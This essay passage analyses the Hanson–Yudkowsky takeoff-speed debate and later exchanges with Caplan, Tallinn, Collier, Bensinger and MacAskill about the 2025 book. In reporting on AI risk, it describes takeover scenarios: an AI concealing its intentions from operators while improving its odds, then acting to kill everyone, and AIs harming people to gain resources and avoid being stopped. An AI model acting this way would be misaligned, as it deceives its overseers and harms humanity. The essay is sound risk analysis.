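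### How much risk to take

Hanson had written in "Two Visions Of Heritage" that beliefs and values would keep changing, and he didn't seem very upset about it. Two days after "Wrapping Up", Yudkowsky asked what good things Hanson's future would contain even if almost nobody valued them for their own sake. If the answer was "nothing", he wrote, that future was a universe empty of value, and people should be willing to take "almost any risk" to prevent it.

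Takeoff speed isn't a premise of this argument, which would also apply to a change that took a million years. If success is worth 1 and the drifted future is worth 0, a desperate plan with a 1% chance of success is better than doing nothing, but if the drifted future is worth 0.3, the plan needs more than a 30% chance.

The conclusion also assumes that nothing is worse than an empty universe, which Yudkowsky's own example of the captive minds contradicts. Suppose an empty universe is worth 0 and success is worth 1. If the desperate plan has a 1% chance of success and a 2% chance of producing a future worth −1, its expected value is −0.01, so accepting the empty universe is better. "Almost" may have been meant to exclude such plans.

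In his reply printed in the book, Hanson gave ems who hardly mind dying as an example of a change in values, but he named no good that would survive. He came closer to an answer in his 2023 conversation with Katja Grace, when he argued that people could get conscious AIs cheaply. If so, a market might supply conscious minds even if few people in it cared about consciousness in itself. Yudkowsky would doubt that, but it is another claim about what competition produces.

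Nine days before he asked these questions, Yudkowsky had written that his and Hanson's emotional commitments seemed almost exactly opposed, but that he did not think their "real values are that strongly opposed", though they might have described those values differently and paid attention to different parts of them. Hanson's reply gives some support to the idea that their values were closer. He said it was not obvious that people would reject a singleton if they could choose what kind, but he was wary of the war that might be needed to create one.

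Two people with identical values could disagree in this way. Suppose both value a good singleton at 1, a future shared among many independent powers at 0.4, and a ruinous war at 0. If one thinks an attempt to create a good singleton has a 60% chance of success and will otherwise cause the war, she should support the attempt, while the other should oppose it if he thinks the chance is 20%. Hanson and Yudkowsky probably also differed in their values, since Yudkowsky was still asking on 9 December whether there was any change Hanson would refuse to accept, but Yudkowsky never established that Hanson would be content with a universe in which nothing Hanson valued survived.

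### What Yudkowsky said about speed in 2016 and 2021

Yudkowsky's 2008 fallback was for a world in which AIs could never take over. But in a gradual takeoff, AIs might still become able to overpower everyone after ten years of steady progress. His later statements are mostly about this possibility.

In March 2016 Yudkowsky asked the economist Bryan Caplan which of four statements he denied. The first was that a very intelligent AI can have almost any goal, so it won't automatically be nice. The second was that an AI that doesn't hate people may still harm them to get resources and prevent anyone from stopping it. The third was that AIs might gain ability very rapidly, reach "large absolute differences of capability", or do some mixture of the two. The fourth was that, given the other three, unfriendly AI is a critical problem.

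Because the third statement contains an "or", an AI that passed humans slowly and ended up far above them would satisfy it. So even in a list that includes rapid gain as a premise, Yudkowsky allowed for a dangerous AI that gained its abilities slowly.

Caplan agreed that AIs would not automatically be nice, and he accepted the second statement. But he thought that Hanson had won the foom debate and that neither version of the third statement was plausible. He thought AIs might well be dangerous, mainly because governments would build dangerous ones on purpose, but he found this no scarier than dangerous governments already were. His disagreement with Yudkowsky therefore depended less on takeoff speed than on whether AIs would ever become much more powerful than governments.

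Yudkowsky answered in the comments that how long takeoff lasts is separate from when it begins. He was still confident that it would be short, and said he would be "pretty shocked" if an AI could match people at everything testable in an hour's conversation and life was continuing as we know it two years later. But when he tried to find out why Caplan was not worried, none of his questions was about the speed of takeoff. He asked whether an AI whose only goal was paperclips would be dangerous if it were smarter than us, whether AIs would become much smarter than us, and whether anyone would build one with such a goal by accident.

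Two other commenters repeated part of the 2008 debate without mentioning it. One expected a society of AIs to have its own Interpol, which would restrain a paperclip maximiser. The other asked where the human Interpol that protects squirrels was. A society's police may protect its members from one another without protecting outsiders, which was Yudkowsky's worry about AIs and their legal system.

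By 2021 Christiano had become the main defender of gradual takeoff, although Astral Codex Ten reports that he still gave about a one-in-three chance of a fast one. He had argued that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger effect on the world *sooner*, because weaker systems transform it before superintelligence arrives. Yudkowsky (2021) called this framing disingenuous. He argued that if progress is gradual, superintelligence itself comes later, so the "earlier" effects are early only relative to superintelligence and may still come later than Yudkowsky expected.

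The answer depends on whether a gradual takeoff means earlier disruption or later superintelligence. Suppose that in a sudden takeoff AI has little effect until 2039 and becomes superintelligent in 2040. In Christiano's version of a gradual takeoff, large effects might begin in 2035, with superintelligence still arriving in 2040. In Yudkowsky's version, they might begin in 2039, with superintelligence arriving in 2050. Intelligence enhancement and uploading are slow projects, so his 2008 fallback would be more attractive if superintelligence came ten years later, but not if the disruption only started earlier.

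In September 2021 Jaan Tallinn, an investor and Skype co-founder, raised the possibility of "slow motion doom" in an exchange that he, Bensinger and Yudkowsky made public. Tallinn pointed out that an AI would try to maximise its chance of winning, not its speed. Yudkowsky agreed but thought that people wouldn't see the slow part. He expected the AI to hide its intentions while it raised its chance of success from 90% to 99% and then much higher, and everyone to die within seconds once it acted.

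The AI would wait as long as each extra day improved its odds enough to outweigh what the delay lost. The loss Yudkowsky had in mind was of distant galaxies, which keep moving out of reach as the universe expands. If a day's delay lost one part in a trillion of everything the AI could ever reach, almost any improvement in the odds would justify waiting. An AI that feared a rival would have to move sooner.

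Yudkowsky did not rule out some warning, since a young AI might plot openly before it understood that it should keep its plans secret. But he expected its operators to explain the plotting away, and then to be relieved when it stopped, even though the AI might only have learned to hide it. He didn't expect governments to do much better. Covid-19 had killed some 600,000 Americans by then, and he thought institutions had changed very little in response.

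Christiano found a gradual takeoff attractive mainly because he hoped that years of visible progress would let people notice problems and fix them. Yudkowsky thought that the most dangerous problems would not be visible and that people would handle the visible ones badly. Someone who shares both of Yudkowsky's beliefs has little reason to relax if she learns that takeoff will last ten years, whatever her attitude to value drift. In the same exchange, Yudkowsky said that his model did not strongly constrain how fast an AI would improve on its way to a critical point. He was confident only that an AI that kept improving would eventually reach that point and take off.

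### The 2025 book

The dispute became public again when Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argued that nobody should build a superintelligence with anything like current methods, and that governments should agree to prevent it. One of their proposals was international monitoring for anyone who owned more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024.

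Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, argued that the case for all this depends on a fast takeoff, and that Yudkowsky and Soares's book hardly defends one. They wrote that humanity gets only one shot at the real test, so it can't learn from its mistakes. Collier thought this would follow only if existing AIs were so unlike a superintelligence that studying them taught us nothing. She argued that if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast, people will have more than one chance. Yudkowsky told her, after an earlier version of the review, that he did not believe his arguments depended on fast takeoff, but she disagreed. In a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to her review, she withdrew some of her wording about foom but still said that the book's scenario makes no sense without a "pretty radical discontinuity" between the first human-level AI and earlier systems.

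Collier and MIRI disagree about what kind of takeoff the book describes. Three of its chapters tell a story in which an AI takes over the world. Collier wrote that fast takeoff plays a major role in the story. Rob Bensinger of MIRI, in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, called the story's takeoff soft because the AI stops improving at around human level. He said runaway self-improvement was left out partly to show that the book's argument doesn't depend on it.

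The AI in the story does gain new abilities during a sixteen-hour run, but Bensinger wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares based this on how OpenAI's o3 model performed on a set of reasoning puzzles. He thought the field regularly advances in steps of that size, which from a certain point of view add up to fairly smooth curves. But he warned that a smooth rise in ability need not produce a smooth rise in practical power.

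Bensinger illustrated his view of gradual progress with the example of a ruler who feels safe from a coup because he gives his general only one new soldier a day. At some point the general has enough soldiers to win. Until then, tests of his loyalty show how he behaves when a coup would fail, but the ruler needs to know how he will behave when one would succeed. Adding the soldiers slowly doesn't remove that difference. Bensinger thought a gradual takeoff improved humanity's odds about as much as driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one.

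William MacAskill, the philosopher who co-wrote *No Easy Eutopia*, had criticised the book on this point in a short review. He thought a gradual rise to superintelligence was valuable because people could use each generation of AI to help align the next. They would first have to control a system slightly below human level, then work with it to align one at human level, and so on. He called it misguided to say that, because the final attempt would still be all or nothing, a gradual rise would be of little use.

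As an invented example, suppose that without any warnings, the first AI able to take over has a 90% chance of having a fatal flaw, and that a gradual takeoff produces ten harmless failures beforehand, each with a lesson. If each lesson removes a fifth of the remaining risk, the chance falls to about 10%. If each lesson removes only a fiftieth, the chance is still about 74%. MacAskill expects the lessons to carry over fairly well, while Bensinger expects them to yield patches that hide the symptoms and fail once the AI has options nobody tested. They could therefore accept the same takeoff forecast and still give different advice.

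This is a better reply to Collier than the claim that speed is irrelevant. As she says, a gradual takeoff gives people more chances to learn, and it would be strange if those chances were worth nothing. Bensinger conceded that more time would help, but only in the way that an alchemist is more likely to turn lead into gold with ten years than with one. The book's near certainty therefore depends on a very low estimate of how much people would learn, and MacAskill complained that he had still not seen the case for being so confident. He agreed that current work might be insufficient, but he did not see why work done with the help of more capable AIs would be insufficient too, or why only a global moratorium could make a difference.

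Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting AIs to have bad values have also changed, and they now depend less on takeoff speed. Collier points out that in 2006 Yudkowsky assumed programmers would design AIs by hand and expected the AIs' values to shift suddenly as they improved themselves. The book instead emphasises that companies grow AIs through a training process that nobody understands well, so an AI may have strange goals before any takeoff begins. Collier sees Yudkowsky's unchanged conclusion as a sign that he doesn't update on evidence. But we would also expect it to stay the same if a sudden takeoff had never been his only reason for it, as the 2008 comments about dispersed takeoff suggest.

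The years since 2008 don't clearly show whether expecting a gradual takeoff would have changed Yudkowsky's advice, because he never came to expect one. Collier notes that Yudkowsky once expected AIs to go from the ability of a village idiot to that of Einstein in almost no time, and that they have in fact spent years in between. But Yudkowsky told Tallinn that deep learning had advanced faster and earlier than the view he had defended to Hanson implied, and he took the same period as evidence that reality could be more extreme than he had claimed.

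In 2008 Yudkowsky said that if a hard takeoff were impossible, he would pursue AI that doesn't take off. The policy he and Soares now recommend would stop the race towards superintelligence even if takeoff were soft. He could hold both views consistently, since the first assumes that no AI could ever take over. He would give much the same advice whether AI became able to take over slowly or suddenly, as long as he also believed that people wouldn't learn how to make it safe in the meantime.

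MacAskill shows that these beliefs matter more here than a low tolerance of drift. He expects people to lose much of the future's value even if alignment goes well, so he is hardly relaxed about what later minds will want. Yet he puts the risk from AI at between 1% and 10%, depending on how one defines it, and recommends doing many things that each help a little, including monitoring chips and slowing the most explosive period of progress. (Bensinger at first took him to be telling governments to let the race continue, which MacAskill denied.)

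MacAskill's advice does depend on the shape of takeoff. He leans slightly towards thinking that faster AI progress *now* would be good, because it would spread the most rapid period over a longer time and make society take notice sooner. He says he often changes his mind about whether speeding up is a good idea. He expects that once AI fully automates AI research, three to five years of progress will happen in one year, but he sees a 10% to 20% chance of a much larger acceleration.
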